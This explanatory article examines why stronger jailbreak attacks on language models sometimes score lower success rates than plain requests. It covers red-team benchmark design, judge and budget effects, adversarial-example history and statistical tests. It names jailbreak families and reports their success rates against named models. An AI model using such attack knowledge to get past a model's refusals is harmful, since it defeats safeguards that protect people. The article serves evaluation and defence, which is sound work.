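# Why stronger attacks on AI models sometimes score safer than weaker ones

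## What is an inversion, and why is a stronger attack expected to do better?

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out whether those refusals hold, and an attack that gets past them is commonly called a jailbreak. Red-teamers traditionally looked for individual failures that a developer could learn from. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how they increasingly measure how often attacks succeed as well. They apply an attack to each request in a harmful set, send the results to a model, and report the share that drew a harmful answer. Developers and researchers then use these shares to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better than another.

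An inversion is a result in which a stronger attack succeeds less often than a weaker one, so the model looks safer under the stronger attack. A stronger attack is expected to succeed more often, and it usually does, but occasionally an elaborate attack does worse than simply asking.

### The parts of a red-team test

In an invented example, a laboratory tests a chatbot, called the **target model**. The testers write 100 harmful requests and send each one once, unchanged. This is the **direct request**, which is the baseline. A **judge**, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model, labels each answer harmful or harmless. It labels 12 answers harmful.

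Next the testers attack the target, using the same 100 requests. They choose an **adaptive attack**, which changes its prompts in response to the target's answers. A **static attack** would apply one fixed transformation to each request, such as translating it, whatever the target replied. In the adaptive attack, a second language model, the **attacker model**, writes a prompt, reads the reply, rewrites the prompt and tries again, up to five times per request. The judge sees only the answer to the final version of each request and labels 5 of these answers harmful.

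The **attack success rate** (ASR), the share of requests for which the attacker reached the goal, is 12% for the direct requests and 5% for the adaptive attack. Published ASRs generally use this definition, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, although the name suggests a share of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A tester could also report the share of attempts that succeeded, which could be quite different because the adaptive attack made up to 500 attempts.

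Many reports convert the ASR into a **safety score**, which is one minus the ASR or a grade that the testers derive from it. The chatbot scores 88% on direct requests and 95% under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines the **resilience gap** as the safe-response rate on direct requests minus the safe-response rate under attack. A positive gap means that the attack made the model less safe. The chatbot's gap is 88 − 95, or −7 percentage points. Three of the eight models in that benchmark also had negative gaps.

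Whether 5% against 12% is strange depends on why anyone thought the adaptive attack was stronger to begin with.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

Sometimes "stronger" means that the attacker has more access or information. Security researchers describe an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The white-box attacker can always ignore the parameters and do what the black-box attacker does, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. Likewise, an attacker who can read the target's replies should do at least as well as one who cannot.

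"Stronger" can also mean more computation or more tries. In tests of language models, it often means a larger **attempt budget**, the number of responses an attack may draw from the target for each request. An attacker with a budget of fifty can stop after one, so here too the larger budget includes the smaller.

People also often call an attack sophisticated because its wording is more elaborate, but elaborate wording gives no logical reason to expect more success. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack as a transformation that turns a request P into a new prompt P′. The direct request is the transformation that leaves P unchanged. This definition covers both a long fictional frame and the plain question, and it doesn't rank one above the other. A longer prompt may get past a refusal, but it may also obscure the request so much that the target model misses it. Even for image classifiers,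 where attacks are much easier to formalise, Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest in every case, because each one relies on assumptions about the model it targets.

The adaptive attack in the example is stronger in all three ways. It uses the target's replies, gets five tries where the direct request gets one, and has more elaborate prompts. But the target receives only the prompt, so these advantages don't help if the prompt is worse than the plain request.

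An attack may be called "adaptive" because it reacts to individual answers or, as in the older security literature, because somebody designed it around a particular defence. In the older sense, the expectation that stronger attacks do better has a good record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored well-resourced attacks to 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The two senses are easy to confuse. After *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke an image defence named Sabre by fixing one line of code, Sabre's developers replied that they had understood "adaptive" to mean choosing the most suitable of several attacks for each image, whereas their critic had meant an attack built specifically against Sabre.

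### The containment argument

The first two meanings rest on the containment argument. An attacker who can also use the weaker attack, and who is counted as successful if either attack works, cannot do worse than the weaker attack alone.

For each request i, let dᵢ equal 1 if the direct request draws harmful output and 0 if it does not, and let aᵢ do the same for the adaptive attack. An attacker who has both, and needs only one of them to work, scores the larger of dᵢ and aᵢ. That can never be less than dᵢ. Averaging over n requests preserves the inequality:

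(1/n) Σ max(dᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ max( (1/n) Σ dᵢ , (1/n) Σ aᵢ )

In the example, the direct requests broke 12 cases and the adaptive attack broke 5. If 3 of those 5 were among the 12, the combined attacker broke 14. The total would be 12 with complete overlap and 17 with none, so the combined rate cannot fall below 12%. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring defences this way, by taking the most successful attack on each image and then averaging across images. It is more common to average each attack separately and report the best average, which can understate what an attacker with several tools would achieve.

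The argument needs four conditions, and red-team tests of language models often fail to meet them.

The most basic condition is containment, which means that the weaker attack has to remain among the stronger attacker's options and its successes have to count. An attack that *replaces* the direct request does not meet this condition. For example, the benchmark by Maple and colleagues sends each model 264 plain prompts to establish a baseline, then sends the same prompts transformed by a set of attacks. A prompt that drew harmful output when plain and a refusal when transformed lowers the baseline safety score and raises the safety score under attack. With enough such prompts, the gap becomes negative even though the arithmetic is correct. The design suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to measure how a transformation changes a model's behaviour, but it does not estimate how often an attacker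 who could try both versions would succeed.

The chatbot test has the same problem, and would still have it if the attacker model opened every conversation with the plain request, because the judge reads only the last answer. If the target gives a harmful reply in round one, but the attacker model rewrites the prompt anyway and the target refuses in round five, the harmful reply isn't counted.

The judge also has to be the same for both attacks, because dᵢ and aᵢ are labels that a judge assigned. If two judges apply different standards, a difference in ASR may partly reflect the difference between the judges. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's label from the success criterion that the testers care about, and treat the label as an often flawed stand-in for that criterion.

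A fair comparison also requires the attacks to have matching budgets. Testers who allow several tries often use a **best-of-K** rule, which counts a request as broken if any of K responses is harmful. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which rises with K. A plain request with fifty tries may therefore easily beat a clever prompt with one. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of tries.

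Finally, the attacker has to search well. A larger set of options guarantees that the best available choice is at least as good as before, but not that the attacker finds it. This matters a great deal when budgets are equal, because an attacker with ten tries who uses some on rewriting has fewer left for the direct request. To do no worse than plain repetition, the attacker has to notice when repetition is the better use of the budget. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an attack establishes a lower bound on how badly a model can fail, and the true worst case may be well above it.

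If all four conditions hold and chance doesn't explain the result, an inversion means the test contains a mistake. If any condition fails, the inversion may accurately measure something other than the model's safety against a capable attacker.

### Label leaking in image classifiers

Researchers met inversions years before anyone red-teamed a chatbot, in programs that sort pictures into categories. Such a classifier may label a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after an attacker shifts the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is an adversarial example. A standard way to make one is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

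x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its true label, and J measures the classifier's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives which way to change each pixel to increase that error. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in that direction. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the developer mixes adversarial examples into the training data. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, did this with Inception v3, a large classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained one version on FGSM examples and another on examples from a similar one-step attack, which never uses the true label because it pushes the image towards the category the classifier gives the lowest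 probability. They tested each version with the attack it was trained on. The table shows the percentage of images each version classified correctly, with ε in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (uses the true label) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely category (does not) | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

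In the first row, the attack raised accuracy by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues remark that a sound attack should never raise accuracy above the clean level, because the adversary would then be helping the model.

They named the effect label leaking and attributed it to FGSM's use of the true label as an input. The pattern of upward and downward shifts depends on that label, and because FGSM takes only one step, the dependence is simple and regular. A network that sees many such images in training can learn to infer the label from the pattern. In support of this, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to predict.

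The containment argument also shows what went wrong. An attacker free to choose any image within the permitted distance could choose the unaltered one and do no worse than the clean baseline. FGSM lacks that option because it always changes the pixels, so it replaces the clean image just as a rewritten prompt replaces the direct request.

High accuracy under a one-step attack turned out to be a poor guide to safety. Networks trained on the label-free attack classified 72% to 74% of images correctly under that attack at ε = 16, depending on the training run. Under an iterative version with the same ε, a network trained this way classified only 1.5% correctly.

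Later work complicates the explanation somewhat. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a related collapse partway through training, when accuracy suddenly jumps under FGSM and drops under an iterative attack. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) attributes this collapse to the network learning to recognise information that the attack itself wrote into the image. In all of these accounts the network fits traces left by the attack, though they differ on where the information comes from.

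Kurakin and colleagues also went back to an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it had leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected. A test that shows no inversion may therefore still have a flaw that can produce one.

### Five warning signs, and a defence that passed them

By 2018, researchers were regularly proposing defences that seemed to withstand strong iterative attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven seemed strong because of what they named obfuscated gradients, where the defence leaves the attacker without a usable gradient but adversarial examples still exist. New attacks that worked around this problem defeated six of the seven completely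 and one partially. The paper lists five signs of obfuscated gradients.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. Iterative attacks are strictly stronger, so a worse result suggests that the search has become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
3. Attacks with no limit on distortion fall short of 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker could swap the picture for a picture of something else.
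4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none.
5. Raising the limit on distortion does not raise the success rate, even though the higher limit permits every change that the lower one did.

Each sign applies the containment argument in reverse. The stronger attacker has the options it needs to succeed, so if it fails, its search probably missed them. Carlini and colleagues later included the same checks in a longer checklist and advised anyone who sees the first sign to plot success against the number of steps.

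Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list might not catch every case, but many researchers began to treat a clean result on all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) is a defence that adds random noise inside the network, and its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a standard network on 100 ImageNet categories, with and without PNI. Under an ordinary iterative attack, the plain network classified 65.44% of images correctly and the PNI version 70.26%, an apparent gain of almost five points. When the attacker instead averaged 25 gradient computations at each step, which cancelled out most of the noise, the PNI version's accuracy dropped to 62.70%,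 below that of the plain network.

"Broken" here means only that the extra robustness PNI seemed to add disappeared. The network kept the robustness it had from adversarial training. This shows that a test can overstate safety without producing an inversion.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found a different flaw that the usual checks also miss. Many attacks are designed to raise the score of the best wrong category and lower the score of the right one at the same time. On four defended models, an attack designed only to raise the wrong category's score succeeded more often than one designed to do both. The aim of lowering the right category's score had dominated the search and led it in a bad direction.

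### Which signs carry over to language models

The signs that depend on a distance limit do not apply to jailbreaks. Limiting distortion makes sense for images because it keeps a picture of a cat looking like a cat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, since a model should not produce harmful output whatever the input looks like. Researchers therefore let the attacker write anything. This makes the third sign unusable for two reasons. First, a truly unlimited attacker could ask the model to repeat a harmful passage word for word, which might count as a success but would reveal very little. Second, attackers who are seriously trying still fail often. Schwinn and colleagues observe that even unconstrained attacks do not break language models without considerable manual effort, so a success rate well below 100% is ordinary and is not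 evidence of a faulty test.

The fifth sign has no setting to adjust, for the same reason, but the tester can vary the number of attempts instead. Under a best-of-K rule, a tester who keeps the first ten responses and adds forty more cannot get fewer broken requests, provided that the judge's earlier labels stand. A drop in the count would therefore mean there is a bookkeeping error.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is still puzzling in principle, but for language models it is only a weak warning sign. Gradients help much less with text than with images because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do that to a word. Rando and colleagues describe gradient-based search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random, and say that the best attacks often come from human experts. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks typically fall considerably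 short of full success even against models with no defence. When a person without access to the parameters beats a gradient-based attack, the most likely explanation is that the gradient-based attack is poor, so the tester learns little about the target.

The comparison between one step and many also applies to an adaptive attack that stores every prompt and gets credit for the best response, so more rounds should not hurt it. But many attacks that use an attacker model rewrite the prompt and discard the old version, so the fifth round can score lower than the first without any error in the code.

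Random sampling carries over best. Instead of scattering random points around an image, the attacker sends the plain request repeatedly and lets the target's own randomness vary the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. That comparison had reported a 31% success rate for asking once. Asking 50 times at a high randomness setting succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies did not use an identical judge, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the gap between 83% and 60% is harder to explain that way. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and scores it over many tries should first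 show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

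## Where have inversions been measured in language models?

The best-documented inversions come from the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, which the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons released in October 2026.

### Direct requests against a set of static attacks

To choose the requests, the testers ran a public set of about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. In each of 11 hazard categories, ranging from violent crime to privacy, they then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 from each category that were short, clear and easy to transform, for a total of 264 requests. Most models refuse these requests, but they sometimes draw unsafe answers even without an attack.

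The testers then sent the requests to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, first unchanged and then transformed by known jailbreaks such as role-play and encoding. All the attacks were static, and each model answered each prompt once. The testers had chosen each attack's settings by trying several on about 15 other prompts and keeping those that broke three trial models most often. They ran twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because a limitation of the judge affected the other one. They used the same judge and generation settings with and without an attack.

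On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% of responses to direct requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models accounted for most of the increase, with an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave unsafe answers less often under attack than to direct requests.

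The published averages limit how small the negative gaps can be. If every model counts equally, the eight gaps total about 61 points. The gaps for the three smallest models total about 63, so those for the five larger models average slightly below zero. Among these five, GPT-OSS 120B raises the average and MiniMax M2.7's gap was not negative, so the other three gaps must average at least a point or so below zero.

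A model's gap averages over all eleven attacks, so several weak ones can pull it below zero even if one or two work well. Across all eight models, role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding tricks, drew unsafe answers only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely more than the direct requests. Maple and colleagues withhold the results for each attack category on each model, so outsiders can't check whether some attacks worked well on the models with negative gaps.

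They suggest several explanations for the negative gaps. The target may have failed to decode or follow the transformed prompt, or refused because it recognised the jailbreak. The judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer. They also mention genuine robustness and effects of decoding, which is how a model picks its words. They say their results do not distinguish among the main candidates, and they plan to investigate in the next release.

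At least one of the three models is unlikely to be genuinely robust. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI, using requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without modification. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare their rates directly, but a model that an old public jailbreak can defeat is not robust, whatever its resilience gap.

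A year earlier, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reported that none of 39 systems scored better under jailbreak than on plain prompts, and that 35 received a lower grade. If "scored" refers to the five-step grades, any of the four systems whose grade did not change could still have a small inversion. The average gap was 19.8 points, close to that of the small models in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller average gap in version 1.0 as progress in safety, because the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

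### Inversions need direct requests that succeed

If a target refuses every direct request, no attack can succeed less often than asking directly. This limit explains much of where inversions appear, and it is visible in the MLCommons results when the hazards are sorted by how often the direct request worked.

| Hazard | Unsafe, direct (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
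| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
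| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

The attacks brought every hazard to roughly the same level, between 15% and 23%. Violent crimes started far below that range. Sexual content started within it, and is the only hazard with a negative gap across all eight models. Maple and colleagues remark that hazards with high baselines have less room to move, but a rate of 20% could still rise a long way. It seems more likely that the attacks get past some refusals but fail on some requests that would have worked if made directly. Hazards where direct requests often work have more of those successes to lose.

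The same limit applies to the study by Nguyen and colleagues, also from October 2026. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. The attacks included translation, layered fiction, persuasion, automated search for text to append, and two kinds of iterative rewriting. The three judges were a rule that detects refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the larger model Qwen3-30B following a written rubric. The results table also includes scores for the same 50 requests with no attack. Many jailbreak comparisons omit this baseline, which is needed to tell whether an attack did worse than asking directly.

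Combining eight attacks, three targets and three judges gives 72 success rates. Each rate is the share of the 50 requests that the judge counted as broken. Three of the 72 rates are lower than the rate for direct requests.

| Attack | Target model | Judge | Direct requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | Vicuna | Qwen3-30B | 24% | 6% |
| Harmful example dialogues placed before the request | Qwen3-8B | Refusal phrases | 8% | 2% |
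| Layered science fiction | Vicuna | Trained classifier | 4% | 0% |

Counting three inversions in 72 rates understates how common they are. In five of the nine combinations of target and judge, the direct requests never succeeded, so no attack could have a lower success rate. That leaves 32 rates that could have shown an inversion, and three of them did.

The differences in the table amount to nine, three and two requests out of 50, and the two smaller differences could easily be noise. The translation attack tried four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) and kept the highest-scoring answer, while the direct request got one try, so a shortage of tries can't explain why the attack lost. But the result depends heavily on the choice of judge, since the other two judges scored the same attack far above the baseline.

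### A developer's own figures

Developers publish similar comparisons in model cards, which summarise their tests of a new model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of plain harmful requests when it reasoned before replying and 5% when it did not. With jailbreaks added, the rates were 2% and 0%. xAI used several thousand harmful prompts in six languages for the plain test, so the difference is unlikely to come from a handful of requests. The company does not comment on the difference, and concludes that Grok 4.1 refuses almost all harmful requests "even under adversarial attack".

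This may not be a real inversion. xAI says the jailbreak test measures whether the attacks make the model answer requests that "it previously would have refused". If the 2% counts only those requests, it leaves out the ones the model answered without a jailbreak. The two rates should then be added rather than compared, and an attacker who could try each request with and without a jailbreak might succeed on about 9% of them. xAI does not give enough detail to tell whether the 2% was counted this way.

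The same card reports no inversion for a separate filter that screens incoming prompts about restricted biology and chemistry, even though the model's answer rate fell under jailbreak. The filter missed 3% of plain biology requests and 20% of those with an added prompt injection, which is text designed to override a system's instructions. For chemistry, the miss rate rose from 0% to 12%.

The apparent inversion was gone five months later. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on plain requests for both configurations, and rates of 0.01 and 0.02 when the user supplied the jailbreak. Because the rate on plain requests was already zero, the jailbreak rates could not have been lower.

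Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) rarely allow this kind of comparison. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on AgentHarm, which asks the model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, but didn't use jailbreaks. The model went along with 14% of the tasks when reasoning and 4% when not. A second test, AgentDojo, measured only attacks. Neither test has a counterpart to compare it with, so it remains unclear from these results whether agents produce inversions too.

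### Static attacks against adaptive ones

An adaptive attack can also score below a static one, and here the reported differences are much larger. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the network company Cisco. Each model faced 2,006 single adversarial prompts, many built on templates such as impersonation, and several hundred adaptive attacks within longer conversations. The first column below shows the share of single prompts that succeeded, and the second shows the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

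| Target model | Single prompts (%) | Conversations (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |

All three Amazon models looked much safer under the adaptive attack. At least ten of the other twelve looked less safe, including all five Claude models. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of any model in conversation, although single-prompt attacks succeeded against it about a third of the time.

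The two tests used different prompts, and Conley and Chang chose difficult ones for some sensitive subjects. One set may be harder than the other, so the size of any single change means little. But a harder set should have moved the scores of all 15 models in the same direction. The opposite movements suggest that the Nova models respond to the two kinds of attack differently from most of the others. The reason is unknown, and all three Nova models come from one developer, so they are closer to one independent case than to three.

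*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found the expected order on a larger set of requests. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to test four families of attack on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Tree search uses an attacker model to generate many branching versions of a prompt and drop the unpromising ones. Iterative refinement rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion recasts the request once and ignores the reply, and static templates apply fixed changes such as encoding. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judges confirmed it.

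| Attack family | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | Claude Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 11.51 | 6.10 |
| Iterative refinement | 7.98 | 4.30 |
| Persuasion | 3.67 | 0.54 |
| Static templates | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The order is the same for both models. The rates for iterative refinement are less certain because Franco ran it on only about half of the requests. The rate for static templates is a share of attempts, not requests, and each request went through six different templates. Even if every success had fallen on a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only about 1.1% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for Fable 5, still fewer than persuasion. Franco later rescored the results with a stricter panel of five judges, which did not change the order but lowered the rates on Fable 5 to 5.02% for tree search and 0.42% for persuasion.

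Even so, these averages contain reversals. The updated study adds a newer model, Fable 5.1, on which persuasion came close to tree search overall, at 7.63% against 8.75%. Persuasion was ahead on criminal and economic requests, at 15.7% against 11.3%, although it never uses the target's replies. The scoring may partly explain this. In the tree-search run on Fable 5.1, the attacker model also screened answers for apparent success before they reached the judges, so any success it missed was not counted. On Opus 4.8, iterative refinement beat tree search on cybersecurity requests, 18.5% to 11.4%.

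Franco did not send the requests without an attack, so his study can't show whether any of the attacks did worse than simply asking. Static templates are the most likely to have done worse. They would have if Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer to just one plain request in 500.

### How common they are, and how reports can hide them

The two MLCommons releases and the Cisco study together tested 62 models and found six inversions, about one in ten. The table by Nguyen and colleagues shows a similar share, counting only the rates that could have shown an inversion. These figures are only a rough guide, because the studies compare different things and half of the six cases come from a single family of models. Inversions of a model's overall score seem to be uncommon but not extremely rare. They are probably more common in scores for a single attack or a single kind of request, which average over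 fewer results.

Averaging across models hides inversions. The overall MLCommons result is a rise of 7.57 points, although the result fell for three of the eight models. Grades can also hide inversions, since two different scores may fall in the same band.

Testers also remove weak attacks before the comparison starts. Maple and colleagues kept the settings that worked best on their trial models, which is sensible for measuring the danger from good attacks. Researchers who propose a new jailbreak have a stronger motive to drop weak versions, because a version that works less well than the plain request is not worth publishing. If they don't test the plain request, they may never find out that it works better than their jailbreak.

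A low success rate under attack looks like good news, so developers have little reason to question it. An inversion may therefore go unnoticed even when a model card prints it in full, as could have happened with the Grok 4.1 figures, and the estimate of one in ten could be too low. It could also be too high, because people who search for inversions tend to collect the striking ones. A better estimate would need many more studies to report the direct-request rate beside every attack on every target model, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

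## Could the inversion be chance?

The inversions in the table by Nguyen and colleagues rest on fewer than ten requests each. Chance alone can produce differences like these, because a success rate depends on which requests the testers chose and how the target happened to answer them. Testers rarely check for this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

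### How precise is a success rate?

If a target truly gives harmful answers to 10% of some kind of request, a test of 50 such requests will produce five harmful answers on average. But about a quarter of such tests will produce three or fewer, and about one in eight will produce eight or more. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

A 95% confidence interval shows how large the error might be. It is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of the ranges contain the true rate. The textbook version for an observed rate p̂ and n requests is

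p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. This formula works badly for small counts. With no successes it gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester knew that the target never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely:

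[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | Observed rate (%) | Textbook interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.1 |
| 3 of 50 | 6 | −0.6 to 12.6 | 2.1 to 16.2 |
| 12 of 50 | 24 | 12.2 to 35.8 | 14.3 to 37.4 |

Arawjo compared many methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail tests with fewer than 100 items. He strongly advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, because its intervals were nearly always too narrow at these sizes.

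The Wilson intervals in the last two rows, for the direct requests and the translation attack on Vicuna, overlap slightly. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is fairly clear, so the tester has to test the difference itself.

### Comparing two attacks on the same requests

If the tester had used a different set of requests for each attack, the two samples would be independent, and Fisher's exact test would give the p-value. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if both attacks had the same true rate of harmful answers. For the invented chatbot, which gave harmful answers to 12 of 100 direct requests and 5 of 100 under attack, p would be 0.13.

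Red-team tests usually send the same requests both ways, though, so the outcomes come in pairs. A request that succeeds both ways, or fails both ways, says nothing about which way works better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant requests, where the two outcomes differ. Suppose that three of the attack's five successes were also successes for the direct request:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
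|---|---|---|
| Direct request succeeded | 3 | 9 |
| Direct request failed | 2 | 86 |

There are 11 discordant requests. If the attack made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as the observed nine to two would have a probability (p) of 0.065. If all five of the attack's successes had overlapped, the split would have been seven to nothing and p would have been 0.016. With no overlap, p would have been 0.14. The same two published rates can therefore be fairly good evidence of a difference or very poor evidence, and readers can't tell which unless the testers publish the discordant counts.

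The exact version of McNemar's test is somewhat too cautious when there are few discordant pairs. The mid-p variant counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value from 0.065 to 0.039. Arawjo recommends mid-p for small tests, while *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs. Two reasonable methods therefore put the chatbot's inversion on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold, which makes the result borderline. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired differences, runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points and shows this more clearly than either p-value.

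### Four sources of randomness

Chance affects the score through the choice of requests, since another 50 might be easier or harder. The score may also change when the tester repeats the same test, because the target, the attacker model and the judge may each behave differently.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from the choice of questions, which it calls data noise, from the noise in a model's answers to a given question. The variances add up:

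total variance = average variance within a request + variance between requests

Repeating the test on the same requests reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from which requests were chosen. Using more requests reduces the variation from that choice, and so does testing both attacks on the same requests. Requests that are hard for one attack are often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

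Attack success can depend heavily on how difficult the request is. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked two open models with 100 harmful requests, with and without various safeguards. In a statistical model of the results, differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in success on Vicuna-7B and 50% on Llama 2 7B, which refuses more often.

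The target's own randomness depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how freely it varies its wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single safety verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B with the verdict from five tries and found that they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single try was one of the five. Some randomness remains even at temperature 0. When Alotaibi and Ahmed resubmitted 700 identical prompts at that setting, 6.3% of the responses changed, apparently because the server had grouped the prompts into different batches and tiny rounding differences changed some close word choices.

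A judge's labels can vary too. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same judge the same text twice, also at temperature 0, and the harmful-or-harmless label changed in 4.7% of pairs. This kind of noise tends to average out over many requests, unlike a judge's systematic errors.

Attack results vary most in the few studies that have repeated whole runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an evolutionary search for successful prompts three times against each undefended model. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded about 74% of the time, and outcomes had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs, which implies that about 15 requests in 100 changed outcome from one run to another. On Llama 2, it succeeded only about 15% of the time and the correlation was 0.30, so of 15 requests on which one run succeeded, the next would have succeeded on only about six. The judge's agreement with itself on identical responses was much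 higher, at 0.93, which suggests that most of the variation came from the search. The first two runs on Llama 2 supported the main finding on Vicuna, but that result disappeared when the third run was added.

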